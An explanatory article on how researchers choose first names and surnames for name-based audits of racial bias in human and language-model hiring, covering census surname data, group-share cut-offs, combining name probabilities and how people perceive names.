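# Choosing surnames for audits of hiring bias in language models, and whether the findings hold in other countries

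## What does a name-based hiring audit measure?

In a correspondence audit, researchers test for discrimination by submitting matched applications that differ only in a signal of the applicant's group, such as race, and comparing the responses. If that signal is the applicant's name, the experiment is a name-based audit. Social scientists and government agencies have run correspondence audits on employers and landlords for at least fifty years. Researchers now also run them on large language models, the text-generating systems behind products like ChatGPT, because an employer can give a model a stack of résumés and ask whom to interview.

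Researchers run name-based audits because ordinary hiring figures are hard to interpret. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rate 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in a Texas school district on a scale from 1 to 5. White applicants passed more often than Black and Hispanic applicants when the passing score was 4, but less often when it was 5. Neither comparison separates bias from a real difference in qualifications between the groups. Matched applications do, because they are made to have the same qualifications.

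### The experiment in Boston and Chicago

Many later audits follow Bertrand and Mullainathan's (2004) study of American employers, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* Between July 2001 and May 2002, the two economists sent close to 5,000 fictitious résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements for sales, administrative, clerical and customer-service jobs.

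To find names, the researchers tabulated the birth certificates of babies born in Massachusetts between 1974 and 1979 and looked for first names with the highest ratio of frequency in one racial group to frequency in the other. For each name, they then asked thirty people in public places in Chicago what race they thought a person with that name was, and dropped the names that people did not readily associate with either race. Surnames got less attention. A footnote lists nine for the White applicants (Baker, Kelly, McCarthy, Murphy, Murray, O'Brien, Ryan, Sullivan, Walsh) and five for the Black applicants (Jackson, Jones, Robinson, Washington, Williams), but the study reports recognition rates only for first names.

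Most advertisements got four different résumés, two stronger and two weaker, and one of each pair, chosen at random, carried a Black-sounding name. No employer therefore saw the same résumé under two names, which would have revealed the experiment. The résumés with Black-sounding and White-sounding names were comparable on average, because across the whole experiment the same résumé went out sometimes under one kind of name and sometimes under the other.

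Résumés with White-sounding names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with Black-sounding names. That is 50% more callbacks for White-sounding names, and the gap was almost the same in Boston (50%) and Chicago (49%). An extra year of work experience raised the chance of a callback by about 0.4 percentage points, so a White-sounding name helped about as much as eight more years of experience. A stronger résumé also helped more with a White-sounding name, raising the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8%. With a Black-sounding name, the rate rose from 6.2% to 6.7%, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

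### The same design with a model as the reader

A researcher auditing a language model can submit exactly the same résumé twice under different names, which Bertrand and Mullainathan could not do with employers. If the two requests are sent separately, the model has no record of the first when it answers the second. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) took this approach. They gave each of fourteen models a real job posting and an invented candidate profile, told it to act as a hiring manager, and asked for a one-word answer, "yes" or "no", on whether the candidate should get a phone screen. The two profiles in each pair had the same education, employment history, age and gender, and differed only in first name and surname.

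The usual summary of such an experiment is the callback gap, the difference between two groups in the rate at which applicants advance, in percentage points:

callback gap = (share of White-named applicants advanced − share of Black-named applicants advanced) × 100

A positive number means that the White-named applicants did better. Take an invented audit of 200 résumés, each submitted once under a White-sounding and once under a Black-sounding name:

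| Model's answers to the pair | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Yes to both names | 98 |
| Yes to the White-sounding name only | 12 |
| Yes to the Black-sounding name only | 6 |
| No to both names | 84 |

The imaginary model advances White-named applicants 110 times out of 200, or 55%, and Black-named applicants 104 times, or 52%, a callback gap of 3 points. A gap like this is easy to misjudge without the base rate. In Boston and Chicago the gap was nearly the same, 3.2 points, but White-named applicants there received 50% more callbacks. Here they receive about 6% more, because the model advances over half of all applicants.

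The whole gap comes from the 18 pairs in which the name changed the answer, since 12 minus 6, divided by 200, is again 3%. A fair coin tossed 18 times splits at least as unevenly as 12 to 6 about one time in four, so this audit would not be good evidence of bias. A larger sample would help, and one is easy to collect when the reader is a model. Gao and colleagues scored 24,024 pairs per model, enough to make even a gap of 2.12 points in one older model statistically clear. In audits of human employers, most of the sample also adds nothing to the gap. In Boston and Chicago, 83% of the advertisements produced no callback for any of the applicants.

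Some auditors ask for a score instead of a yes or no. A score can pick up a shift too small to change any yes-or-no decision. In the correspondence experiment that followed their first comparison, Gaebler and colleagues rewrote each real application in eight versions, one for each combination of four racial groups and two genders, and compared the average ratings. They changed pronouns and other hints along with the names, so the audit was not purely name-based. Whether a small shift in score matters to an applicant depends on how close their score is to the employer's cut-off.

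An auditor can also show a model several candidates at once and ask for a ranking. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, gave five models a single profile under four names, one per racial group, and allowed ties. The models tied the candidates every time, but they also tied candidates who differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties are not evidence about race specifically. To get a usable ranking, the researchers had to vary the quality of the applications and rotate the names, so that each group appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each position on the list. They advise treating an audit's result as holding for the format and wording it tested, and trying several formats and wordings.

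### From a name to a decision

Three conditions connect the name on the résumé to the gap in the results. The name has to be common in the intended group and rare outside it. The reader has to perceive the ethnicity the auditor had in mind, and then act on that perception.

People don't always recognize a name as Black, even when it is more common among Black people. Gaddis (2017) points out in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?* that auditors tend to assume they will. Bertrand and Mullainathan found that many of the people they asked in Chicago did not see Maurice and Jerome as Black names, although birth records showed that the names were distinctively Black. Gaddis found 89 name-based audits of race, and researchers had tested the names on people beforehand in fewer than one in five.

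The callback gap shrinks when only some employers link a name to the intended group. Suppose that employers who take an applicant to be Black are 4 percentage points less likely to call, and that 70% of employers read the name that way while the rest treat it like any other name. The audit will show a gap of 2.8 points. If only 25% of employers recognize the signal, the gap will be 1 point, even though the prejudice is the same. For a single model, the gap is averaged over names instead of employers, since the model may link some names on the list to the group and not others. If an audit finds no gap, the employers or model may have treated the groups alike or may not have recognized the groups from the names, and the callback gap doesn't show which.

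An auditor can check whether a model links names to the intended race and gender. Gaebler and colleagues gave the rewritten applications back to the models and prompted them to identify each applicant's race and gender. In most cases, the answers matched the intended ones more than 90% of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran did not measure this, and they acknowledge that weak recognition could have shrunk the differences they were looking for. The check measures only association, which is what a model links to a name when prompted. A decision effect is the change in the model's score or choice when only the name changes, and a model can have the association without it affecting the decision.

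An audit can also mislead in the other direction, when a reader reacts to something in the name other than race. Tyrone or Latoya might suggest a poor family as well as a Black one. Bertrand and Mullainathan used mothers' education to check for this. Among Black girls born in Massachusetts with one of the names in their experiment, 61% had mothers who had finished high school, compared with 70% of all Black girls born there. If employers were reacting to class, names whose bearers had better-educated mothers should have drawn more callbacks. Within each of the four sets of names (by race and gender), those names tended to draw fewer, though the correlation was never strong enough to rule out chance.

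That is only limited reassurance. Each set had only eight or nine usable names, and each woman's name appeared on about 200 résumés and each man's on about 70. Callback rates for the Black women's names ranged from 2.2% for Aisha to 9.6% for Ebony, a spread that could hide many patterns. The question has received little attention since. Crabtree et al. (2022) found few studies that test whether names are a valid signal of race, and many of those do not look closely at what else the names convey.

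Strictly, the callback gap is the effect of a name. Bertrand and Mullainathan note that their results do not represent the average Black applicant, who may not have such a distinctive name. Other cues to the same group, such as dialect or an explicit statement, may produce different gaps. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites work by Tonneau and colleagues, with 14.8 million prompts, in which different cues for the same group changed models' responses in only partly overlapping ways.

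### What first names and surnames signal

Parents' choice of a first name reflects their taste, their schooling and the fashion of the decade as well as their ethnicity. In New York birth records from 1994 to 2012, Gaddis found that about 92% of boys named DaQuan had Black mothers, as did about 92% of boys named Jabari. But 57% of the mothers who chose Jabari had at least some college education, compared with 13% of those who chose DaQuan. An auditor who picks either name therefore picks a social class as well as a race, probably without meaning to.

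Apart from changes at marriage, people mostly inherit their surnames, so a surname reflects where the family came from more than the parents' taste. How strongly surnames signal ethnicity therefore varies by group in the United States. Many Hispanic and Asian Americans descend from fairly recent immigrants whose surnames few other Americans had. With names like Emily Garcia and Emily Nguyen, readers can infer almost nothing about ethnicity from the first name, so they rely on the surname.

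Most Black Americans, by contrast, descend from people enslaved in the United States, and their surnames are largely English ones that White families also have. An applicant named Emily Jones could be Black or White. Gaddis notes from census data that only nine of the 1,000 most common American surnames belong mainly to Black people. An audit comparing Black and White applicants therefore has to signal race mostly through first names, but only some Black people have a distinctive one. In the New York records, 18.9% of the Black children had a first name that Black mothers gave more often than White mothers did.

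Even a surname that strongly signals ethnicity is an incomplete signal. Health researchers and political scientists who estimate ethnicity from records usually combine the surname with the home address. *Using the Census Bureau's Surname List to Improve Estimates of Race/Ethnicity* (Elliott, Morrison and colleagues, 2009) tested this on 1.9 million members of a health plan and found the combination 41% more statistically efficient than the surname alone. Résumés carry addresses too, which is why Bertrand and Mullainathan assigned theirs at random. *Race and ethnicity data for first, middle, and surnames* (Rosenman, Olivella and Imai, 2023) reports that in six Southern states, where Asian Americans are about 2% of registered voters, the standard method missed half of them, and still missed 41% with much richer name data. An auditor looking for clear signals will leave such people out, and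 the results will describe applicants whose names are easy to place.

### Moving a list, moving a finding

Most audits borrow their names from existing lists. Gao and colleagues drew theirs partly from Bertrand and Mullainathan's list, so some of the names they put on entry-level applications in 2026 came from birth records of people who are now about fifty, born in the 1970s. A list transfers to another place or period if its names still signal the intended groups there. Transfer of the finding is a separate question, which is whether a model treats comparable groups elsewhere, under suitable local names, as it treated the groups first tested.

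Bertrand and Mullainathan took the names for their experiment from Massachusetts and checked them on people in Chicago, who mostly read them as intended, so the list transferred. The finding also transferred, since the ratio of callbacks was nearly equal in Boston and Chicago. But the experiment compared only two big cities in one country, in one year.

Suppose an auditor in Manchester borrows the American names, tries them on a model that screens applicants for British jobs, and finds no gap. The model might take Lakisha Washington for an American. Murphy, O'Brien and Sullivan, which stood for the White majority in Boston, are Irish names in England and point to a minority. Because the names don't represent the same groups in Britain, the auditor has learned almost nothing about how the model would treat a Black British applicant called Okafor, and hasn't tested whether the American finding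 holds there.

Rosenman and colleagues wanted to use their Southern voter records for the whole United States. They noted that a name's group share (the proportion of its bearers who belong to a group) would carry over only if, among people with the same name, race were unrelated to where they live. For example, a Robinson in Georgia would have to be as likely to be Black as a Robinson in Oregon. When they compared their surname figures with national census figures, the correlations were 95% or higher for White, Black, Hispanic and Asian Americans, but 16% for the small mixed category of everyone else. This is a good result for most of the surname list, but it covers only one country and one set of racial categories.

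Gaebler and colleagues made a modest test of whether the finding held elsewhere. Using GPT-3.5, they replaced the racially diverse Texas school district in their applications with a mostly White one in West Virginia, and the differences in ratings persisted. But they kept the American names and groups. An audit in another country would need different names, and researchers would first have to decide which groups there are comparable to Black or Hispanic Americans.

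## How are surnames chosen from US population data?

Most name lists for American audits start from a table of surnames that the US Census Bureau publishes after each ten-yearly census. For every fairly common surname, the table gives the number of people who have it and the percentage of them in each racial or ethnic group. An auditor who builds a list from the table usually works like this:

1. Choose a source for surnames and, usually, another for first names.
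2. Look up each surname's group share, P(group | surname).
3. Drop every surname whose share falls below a cut-off, often 0.9.
4. Drop the rare surnames that remain, because readers may never have seen them.
5. Pair the surviving surnames with first names that signal the same group and the intended gender.

*Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) followed these steps for an experiment on how four models summarize résumés. It took one surname per group from the most common surnames of 2010: Yang for Asian applicants, Washington for Black applicants, Vazquez for Hispanic applicants and Schwartz for White applicants. Its stated cut-off was 0.9, but only a little over 87% of people named Washington were Black in 2010, according to the Census Bureau's *Hispanic Surnames Rise in Popularity*, so that name should have been excluded. The first names came from a list compiled for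 *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* (Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues, 2024). That list used a cut-off of 0.8, which *Bias in the Tails* reports as 0.9.

Neither slip matters much by itself, since Washington is about as distinctively Black as a common American surname gets. But they show that a cut-off of 0.9 is easy to meet with an Asian or Hispanic surname and very hard with a Black one.

### Where the numbers come from

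The Census Bureau's *Frequently Occurring Surnames from the 2010 Census* lists the 162,253 surnames that occurred at least 100 times. Americans reported about 6.3 million different surnames that year, and 62% of these occurred only once.

On 14 April 2026 the Census Bureau released the equivalent data for 2020 in *Frequently Occurring First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026). It includes 156,621 surnames and 53,615 first names. The bureau had not tabulated first names since 1990, so auditors can now take first names and surnames from the same population.

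Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction*, calculate that the new surname file covers about 90% of the population. The rest have rare surnames and are more often from immigrant families. In North Carolina and Florida, 16 to 18% of Asian voters and 10 to 12% of Hispanic voters have a surname that isn't in the file, compared with 6 to 11% of White voters. The file therefore leaves out some immigrant communities before an auditor chooses any names, although an auditor wouldn't want most of the missing surnames anyway because readers wouldn't recognize them.

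The Census Bureau's 2000 surname file defines "White" as people who are not Hispanic and reported White as their only race, and it defines "Black" the same way. "Asian" includes Pacific Islanders. People who report being both Black and White are counted only in a column for two or more races, a group that made up about 4% of the population in 2020.

The percentages are also less exact for rare surnames. To protect privacy, the bureau blanked out very small numbers in the 2010 file. For 2020 it altered the counts slightly, and some counts in the version for researchers are negative. This doesn't affect common surnames like Smith, but for a surname with 100 bearers, changing a group's count by five moves its share by five percentage points. This is a second reason, besides recognition, to set a minimum frequency.

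Before April 2026, auditors had to look elsewhere for first names. One source is a set of tables that Rosenman, Olivella and Imai made from the voter files of six Southern states, where voters report their race when they register. The tables cover 136,000 first names and 338,000 surnames, about twice as many surnames as the census file, but they describe only registered voters in one region.

Another source is a list of 4,250 first names that Tzioumis (2018), in *Demographic aspects of first names*, compiled from American mortgage applications made in 2007 and 2010. He kept names with at least 30 bearers, out of 91,526 different first names in the data. He also kept names with 15 to 29 bearers if all of them belonged to the same racial or ethnic group, such as Takashi, whose 17 bearers were all Asian. Shares based on only 30 people are imprecise. If 27 out of 30 people with a name are Black,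 its measured share is 0.9, but the true share could easily be 0.8. Mortgage applicants are also better off than most people, and probably older than many job applicants.

Tzioumis tested his list on 20,000 applicants to another lender. Half of the Hispanic applicants had a first name whose bearers were at least 65% Hispanic, but most Black applicants had a first name whose bearers were less than 20% Black. As in the New York birth records, only a minority of Black applicants had a distinctively Black first name.

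The Social Security Administration publishes yearly counts of the first names given to babies. The data go back to 1880 and include any name given to at least five babies in a year, according to Time's *The Social Security Administration’s Baby Names Data*. They record sex but not race, so auditors mostly use them to label a name as male or female. They would also be useful for checking that a fictitious applicant's name fits their age, since the census combines all ages. The Census Bureau's *List of Top 15 Last Names in the United States Has Changed* found little overlap between the most popular names of babies born in 2020 and those of the whole population that year.

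### Distinctive surnames and typical ones

In 2010, 2,442,977 people in the United States were named Smith, and 23.11% of them were Black. These roughly 565,000 people made up about 1.5% of all Black Americans, making Smith one of the most common surnames among Black Americans. But hardly anyone would choose it to signal a Black applicant, because about three in four people named Smith are not Black.

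The group share, P(group | surname), measures how distinctive a surname is. Name frequency within the group, P(surname | group), measures how typical it is. Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(surname | group) = P(group | surname) × P(surname) / P(group)

Here P(surname) is the proportion of the whole population with that surname, and P(group) is the proportion of the population in the group. Within one group, P(group) is the same for every surname, so this formula ranks surnames by how many members of the group have each one.

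Wei, Carvalho and Stamper (2024), in *Uncovering Name-Based Biases in Large Language Models Through Simulated Trust Game*, chose their surnames by the second quantity. They had three small models, two of them in two versions, predict how much money one player in a game would entrust to another, and the prompt identified the players only by a title and a surname, such as "Ms. Lopez" and "Mr. Tsosie". (The amounts differed by the second player's race in all five versions.) Earlier researchers had taken every surname with a share above some high threshold, such as 90%, and then picked the most common. Wei and colleagues object that this can let in distinctive surnames that few people have. Their own ranking for Black Americans looks quite different from a ranking by share:

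| Surname | Black share of bearers, 2010 | Rank by frequency among Black Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Williams | 47.68% | 1 |
| Johnson | 34.63% | 2 |
| Smith | 23.11% | 3 |
| Washington | over 87% | 18 |

Of the four surnames, Washington has by far the highest share of Black bearers, but fewer Black people are named Washington than Smith. Washington is the better choice if an auditor wants the reader to infer that an applicant is Black, and Williams is better if the aim is to use surnames that are common among Black Americans. However, more than half of the people named Williams are not Black.

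The conflict is much smaller for Hispanic Americans. In 2010, 92 to 95% of the people with each of their three most frequent surnames, Garcia, Rodriguez and Hernandez, were Hispanic. The conflict is also small for most common Asian American surnames, such as Nguyen (96% Asian) and Kim (94%). Lee is an exception, because it is the second most frequent surname among Asian Americans but only 42% of the people named Lee are Asian. Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *ℓBISG*, had a language model write a list of Asian surnames, and the list included Lee, although most Florida voters named Lee are White or Black. A name can readily seem Asian and still belong mostly to other people, because Asian Americans are a small part of the population.

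Wei and colleagues rank surnames by frequency, but their White list starts with Miller and leaves out Smith, even though there were 1.7 million White Smiths in 2010 and under a million White Millers. They seem to have listed each surname only under the group most overrepresented among people with that name, compared with the group's share of the population. The Black share of Smiths is almost twice the Black share of the population, while the White share is only about 1.2 times the corresponding figure. Smith therefore counts as a Black surname under this rule, although 71% of Smiths are White.

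Wei and colleagues knew that names like these were too ambiguous to use with only a title. They therefore asked each model whether statements such as "Mr. Johnson is African American" were true or false, and kept the 17 surnames per race and gender for which the model distinguished most clearly between the groups. Although the researchers had started with typical surnames, this last step led them back to distinctive ones. For the Black players, the Llama 2 list included Jackson and Robinson but not Smith, Johnson or Williams. It also included the West African surnames Diallo, Balogun, Asante and Mensah.

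### Putting a first name and a surname together

In most audits the applicant has a first name too, and the two together can be a much stronger signal than either alone. A formula for combining them comes from the methods researchers use to estimate ethnicity from records. With the home address left out, it is:

P(group | first name, surname) = [P(group | first name) × P(group | surname) / P(group)] ÷ [the sum of the same expression over all groups]

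The formula divides by P(group) because each of the two shares already reflects the group's size, so multiplying them counts that size twice. The final division makes the results for all groups add up to 100%.

The formula assumes that first name and surname are independent within each group. Among Black Americans, for example, it assumes that a person with the surname Williams is as likely to be called Latoya as a person with the surname Pierre. The census files can't be used to check this because they contain no combinations of first and last names (Census Bureau, 2026).

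This example pairs the surname Smith with an invented first name whose bearers are 70% Black, 20% White, 5% Hispanic and 5% from other groups. The surname shares below are for 2010 and the population shares are for 2020, which is close enough for an example.

| Group | First name | Smith | Population | First name × Smith ÷ population | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 70% | 23.1% | 12.1% | 1.337 | 83% |
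| White | 20% | 70.9% | 57.8% | 0.245 | 15% |
| Hispanic | 5% | 2.4% | 18.7% | 0.006 | under 1% |
| Everyone else | 5% | 3.6% | 11.4% | 0.016 | 1% |

The last column is each group's number divided by 1.604, the sum of all four. The surname Smith raises the probability that this applicant is Black from 70% to 83%, even though most Smiths are White. Smith is weak evidence that someone is Black because it is more common among Black Americans than in the rest of the population. With the same first name and the surname Miller, whose bearers are 84% White and 11% Black, the probability is 67%. With Garcia it is 9%, and the applicant is most probably Hispanic. With Washington it is about 99%, even if every Washington who isn't Black is White.

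An auditor comparing Black and White applicants may therefore not need distinctive surnames. If a first name is 92% Black, 4% White, 2% Hispanic and 2% everyone else, an applicant with that name and the surname Smith has about a 97% probability of being Black. If the first name is instead 90% White, 2% Black, 5% Hispanic and 3% everyone else, the applicant has about a 95% probability of being White. The auditor could call both applicants Smith and vary only the first name, so the surname couldn't explain a difference in the results. This wouldn't work for applicants whose ethnicity is signaled by their surname, such as Emily Garcia or Emily Nguyen, and it relies entirely on first names, which also signal class.

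These are calculations about populations, and a reader who doesn't know that Smith is relatively common among Black Americans won't adjust for it.

The independence assumption is doubtful wherever a broad category contains communities with different names. Chinese, Korean and Vietnamese families all count as Asian, but a Vietnamese first name goes with a Vietnamese surname far more often than the formula assumes. Dasanaike and Imai avoided the assumption by training a model on full names from Southern voter files. For voters whose surnames were missing from the census file, the model predicted race better than their methods that treated the parts of a name separately.

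For an audit, the practical risk is that a name looks made up. The formula can give a combination a probability of almost 100% for the intended group even if hardly anyone has that name. The risk is greater when an auditor draws first names and surnames without regard to group. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, named their competing applicants this way, and one of them is called Howard Cardona. Someone could have that name, but a reader will find it harder to tell which group he belongs to than with Howard Miller or Luis Cardona.

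### Whom a high cut-off selects

Bone and colleagues used more carefully chosen names for the applicants whose race they varied. They took these names from a correspondence audit of large American employers by Kline, Rose and Walters (2022). The audit's first names combine Bertrand and Mullainathan's list with racially distinctive names from speeding-ticket records, and its surnames come from the 2010 census. There are 19 first names for each combination of race and gender and 26 surnames for each race, which gives 494 possible full names per combination.

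None of the 26 White surnames is typically English. Nine are best known as surnames of the Amish and Mennonites, Protestant communities of Swiss and German origin (Burkholder, Byler, Graber, Hershberger, Hostetler, Mast, Stoltzfus, Troyer and Yoder). Twelve more are German (Bauer, Becker, Klein, Kramer, Meyer, Mueller, Roush, Schmidt, Schneider, Schroeder, Schultz and Schwartz), four are Scandinavian (Carlson, Erickson, Larson and Olson), and one is Irish (Gallagher).

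Choosing surnames with a very high White share can produce a list like Kline, Rose and Walters's without any preference for Amish families. A surname has a very high White share if few people of any other group have it, which rules out English surnames because so many Black Americans have them too. Only 84% of people named Miller are White, even though Miller is the first surname on Wei and colleagues' White list. The surnames that qualify tend to belong to families who came from continental Europe and seldom passed their names on to Black Americans. The Amish, who mostly marry each other, are an extreme case, and almost 98% of people named Yoder are White.

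*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) sorts the surnames in North Carolina's voter file into nine groups, mostly by region of origin and wave of immigration. One group contains German, Nordic and Irish surnames, and another contains surnames from southern and eastern Europe. But the surnames of White Americans whose families have been in the country for generations are in the same group as those of Black Americans, called "Anglosphere and Black".

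Kline, Rose and Walters use 26 Black surnames: Alston, Battle, Bethea, Bolden, Booker, Braxton, Chatman, Diggs, Felder, Francois, Hairston, Hollins, Jean, Jefferson, Lockett, Louis, McCray, Muhammad, Myles, Pierre, Randle, Ruffin, Smalls, Washington, Winston and Witherspoon. Most are old surnames in the American South. Francois, Jean, Louis and Pierre are French surnames that are common among Haitian immigrants to the United States and their children. Muhammad suggests that a person is Muslim as well as Black. The list includes none of the ten most common surnames among Black Americans.

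Four of the five Black surnames that Bertrand and Mullainathan used are among those ten, and their White surnames were mostly Irish. Washington is the only surname that appears in both audits, although both compared "Black" with "White" applicants.

The 2020 census shows the same pattern. The Journal's *Asian surnames have been the fastest growing in the U.S* lists Yoder, Friedman, Schwartz, Weiss and Krueger as the leading surnames for White people, and Pierre, Washington, Jefferson, Mohamed and Booker for Black people. These are almost certainly the reasonably common surnames with the highest share of White or Black bearers. The article calls them the most frequent surnames, but far more White Americans are called Smith than Yoder. Friedman, Schwartz and Weiss are often Jewish surnames, Krueger is German, and Yoder is Amish or Mennonite. Pierre is Haitian, and Mohamed belongs mainly to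 Muslim families, many of them recent immigrants from Africa.

The same article lists Xiong, Zheng, Zhu, Zhao and Vang for Asian Americans. These are Chinese or Hmong surnames (the Hmong are a people from the highlands of Southeast Asia and southern China). Filipino Americans are one of the largest Asian groups, but many have Spanish surnames such as Santos or Reyes, which no cut-off based on the share of a surname's holders who are Asian will select. An auditor who uses only Yang for the Asian applicants leaves out Lee and all Indian and Filipino surnames.

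"White" on such a list therefore means something like "White, and not of English descent", and "Black" means a mixture of long-established Southern families, Haitian families and Muslims. If a model scores Jacob Stoltzfus differently from Jermaine Pierre, the cause could be race, religion, immigration or an association with farming. The cut-off makes the intended group clearer, but it also introduces these other signals.

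A longer list reduces the problem. With 26 surnames per group, the Amish ones are about a third of the White list, and the auditor can leave them out and see whether the gap changes. This check is impossible with only one surname per group. Nghiem and colleagues call every Black applicant Washington, which is also the name of a president and a capital city, and every White applicant Schwartz. Their design cannot separate an effect of these two surnames from an effect of race.

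Lengthening the list doesn't make it representative, though, and the problem is worst for White applicants. According to the Census Bureau, the ten most common surnames among Hispanic Americans covered 14.2% of them in 2020, while the ten most common among White Americans covered only 4.4%. In 2010, 26 surnames were enough to cover a quarter of the Hispanic population. The same number of White surnames will cover far less, especially if the auditor has removed the most common ones because too many Black Americans share them.

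Auditors can defend the cut-off by arguing that the callback gap shrinks when readers don't recognize the group. This is a good argument when the surname has to signal the group, as it does for Hispanic and Asian applicants and did in the trust game. It is weaker in an audit of Black and White applicants with first names like Latoya and Todd. Judging by the arithmetic, using an ordinary surname there would weaken the signal only a little.

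### The same surname for men and women

Kline, Rose and Walters used the same 26 surnames for men and women of each race. Nghiem and colleagues used one surname per race for both men and women, and explain that this keeps the signal consistent within a racial group. If Julie Schwartz and Todd Schwartz get different scores, the surname can't be the reason. Sharing surnames is also convenient, because most American surnames have no masculine and feminine forms and the census table doesn't show how many people with each surname are women.

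Surnames are a weaker sign of ethnicity for women, because most married American women take their husband's surname. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (Dasanaike, 2026) measured the difference using more than 38 million registered voters in six Southern states who had reported their own race. It estimated each voter's race from first name, surname and address. The estimate was right for 64.8% of Asian men but only 55.2% of Asian women, and for 85.8% of Hispanic men but only 79.0% of Hispanic women. The difference was small among White voters, and among Black voters the estimate was slightly more accurate for women.

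Much of this comes from marriages between people of different groups. In these states, 13.1% of Asian women and 5.8% of Hispanic women shared the surname of a partner of another race. North Carolina's old voter files, which record women's earlier surnames, allowed a direct test. Among Hispanic women who had taken the surname of a partner of another race, the method identified 10.9% correctly by their current surname and 50.6% by their earlier one. For Asian women the figures were 13.5% and 40.1%. Women whose partner was of the same race were no easier to identify by their earlier surname, so the married surname seems to be responsible. But it explains only part of the gap between Asian men and women, which fell from 9.6 points to 4.9 when women with a surname from a partner of another race were left out.

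The Census Bureau allowed for this when it compiled its list of Spanish surnames from the 1990 census. Dasanaike notes that it excluded women who had ever been married.

An audit that represents Asian women with surnames like Nguyen or Yang leaves out an Asian woman who became Emily Miller when she married. An employer or model reading her application may not treat her as Asian. The results describe a smaller share of Asian women than of Asian men. The audit doesn't put any real woman in the wrong group, because the auditor invents the applicants.

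The shared surname could also distort a comparison between the sexes. A reader may suspect that Emily Garcia married into the name, but is less likely to suspect this of Michael Garcia. If an audit then finds a smaller penalty for Hispanic women than for Hispanic men, the reason may be that fewer readers took the women to be Hispanic. The auditor can check for this by testing recognition of the full names separately for men and women. Wei and colleagues tested each surname with both "Mr." and "Ms.", and found that one of their models, Phi-2, classified Mr. Bean as White but not Ms. Bean.

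## Do people read the names as the auditor intends?

According to the formula for combining a first name with a surname, a woman called Bria Washington is almost certain to be Black, but readers don't judge names by this formula. When Gaddis showed Americans the first name Bria with a typically Black surname, fewer than 65% associated it with a Black person.

Gaddis recruited 7,881 people in 2014 and 2015 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each saw eight typically Black, eight typically White and four Hispanic first names. Gaddis randomized whether the names appeared alone or with a surname, and which kind of surname. Respondents typed the race or ethnicity they associated with each name, or "none". The table gives the share of answers that matched the first name's group.

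| Surname shown | Black first names read as Black | White first names read as White |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 87.3% |
| Typically Black | 82.5% | 67.9% |
| Typically White | 66.5% | 92.4% |
| Hispanic | not reported | 17.8% |

With Black first names, the surname makes a moderate difference. A Black surname raises the recognition rate by 7.5 points, and a White surname lowers it by 8.5. But respondents usually don't read a name as Black when only the surname is Black. They still read about two thirds of the White first names as White when the surname was Washington, Jefferson, Booker, Banks, Jackson or Mosley, although most people with each of those surnames are Black. At most 32% of the answers were "Black", and the share was probably lower because that 32% also includes any "none" answers.

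A Hispanic surname, such as Hernandez or Orozco, overrides the first name almost completely. Landgrave and Weller (2021), in *Do Name-Based Treatments Violate Information Equivalence?*, found the same with names they had chosen for an experiment on state legislators. Between 80% and 82% of the Mechanical Turk workers they asked took each of Joe Garcia, Joe Martinez, Michael Gonzalez and John Chavez to be Hispanic.

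### Which Black names people recognize

Recognition rates varied widely around the 82.5% average. More than 95% of respondents read DaShawn, Tanisha, Tremayne, Jamal and DaQuan as Black when these names were paired with a Black surname. Sade, Kaylah and Lyric had recognition rates as low as Bria's. Of the 80 Black first names, 30 had recognition rates above 90% and 20 had rates below 75%, which Gaddis considers too low for an experiment.

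Much of the variation is related to the education of the mothers who choose the names. Gaddis sorted the Black names by the share of mothers with at least some college education. Respondents recognized 91.8% of the names in the bottom quarter as Black, 76.8% in the middle half and 59.5% in the top quarter. After Gaddis adjusted for the share of a name's bearers who had Black mothers, the odds that a respondent recognized a name were still 2.8 times as high in the bottom quarter as in the middle half, and less than half as high in the top quarter as in the middle half. The pattern is therefore not simply because educated Black mothers choose names that White mothers also like.

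The names that readers most often recognize as Black are therefore mostly names that less educated mothers give. An auditor who wants to signal race clearly will tend to pick these names, but one who is trying not to signal poverty will tend to pick names that fewer readers recognize as Black.

Recognition also depends on the applicant's sex and the reader's race. Respondents recognized 77.3% of the Black men's names and 71.9% of the Black women's. This gap could distort a comparison between the sexes, as married surnames can. Black respondents recognized Black names more often (79.6%) than White (75.1%) or Asian (67.7%) respondents did.

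A recognition rate also doesn't measure how sure people are. Abel and Burger (2023), in *Unpacking Name-Based Race Discrimination*, asked 1,500 Americans how many out of ten people with a given first name belonged to each group. About 90% of respondents thought White was the most likely race for both Colin and Robert, but on average they gave Colin a 77% chance of being White and Robert only 60%. An auditor using recognition rates would treat the two names as equally White. The respondents then chose workers to hire, and Abel and Burger calculate that a yes-or-no measure of perceived race would have missed about half of the penalty for seeming Black.

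### Lists of names that people have rated

Auditors can find out how Americans read a name without running their own survey. *Validated Names Selection* is a website for choosing names from a database that Crabtree, Kim and colleagues published in 2023. The database contains more than 44,000 ratings of 600 full names by 4,026 people in the United States. For each name, respondents guessed the person's race, income and highest level of education, and whether the person was a US citizen.

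None of the 600 names was read as intended by everyone who rated it. The most reliable for each group were Thomas Wagner, whom 93% of respondents took to be White, Wei Li (91% Asian), Lakisha Jackson (89% Black), and Julio Perez and Guadalupe Rodriguez (both 88% Hispanic). Each name got only about 74 ratings, so chance probably explains a little of the top names' lead. Respondents identified 85% of names from their own group as intended, compared with 71% of names from other groups. The database records who the raters were, so an auditor can use only the ratings from people who resemble the employers in the experiment.

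The question about citizenship is a rough measure of how foreign a name seems. Respondents were about 20 percentage points less likely to think a person was a citizen when the name was Hispanic than when it was White. Names with an Asian surname seemed less foreign when the first name was English, as in Emily Nguyen.

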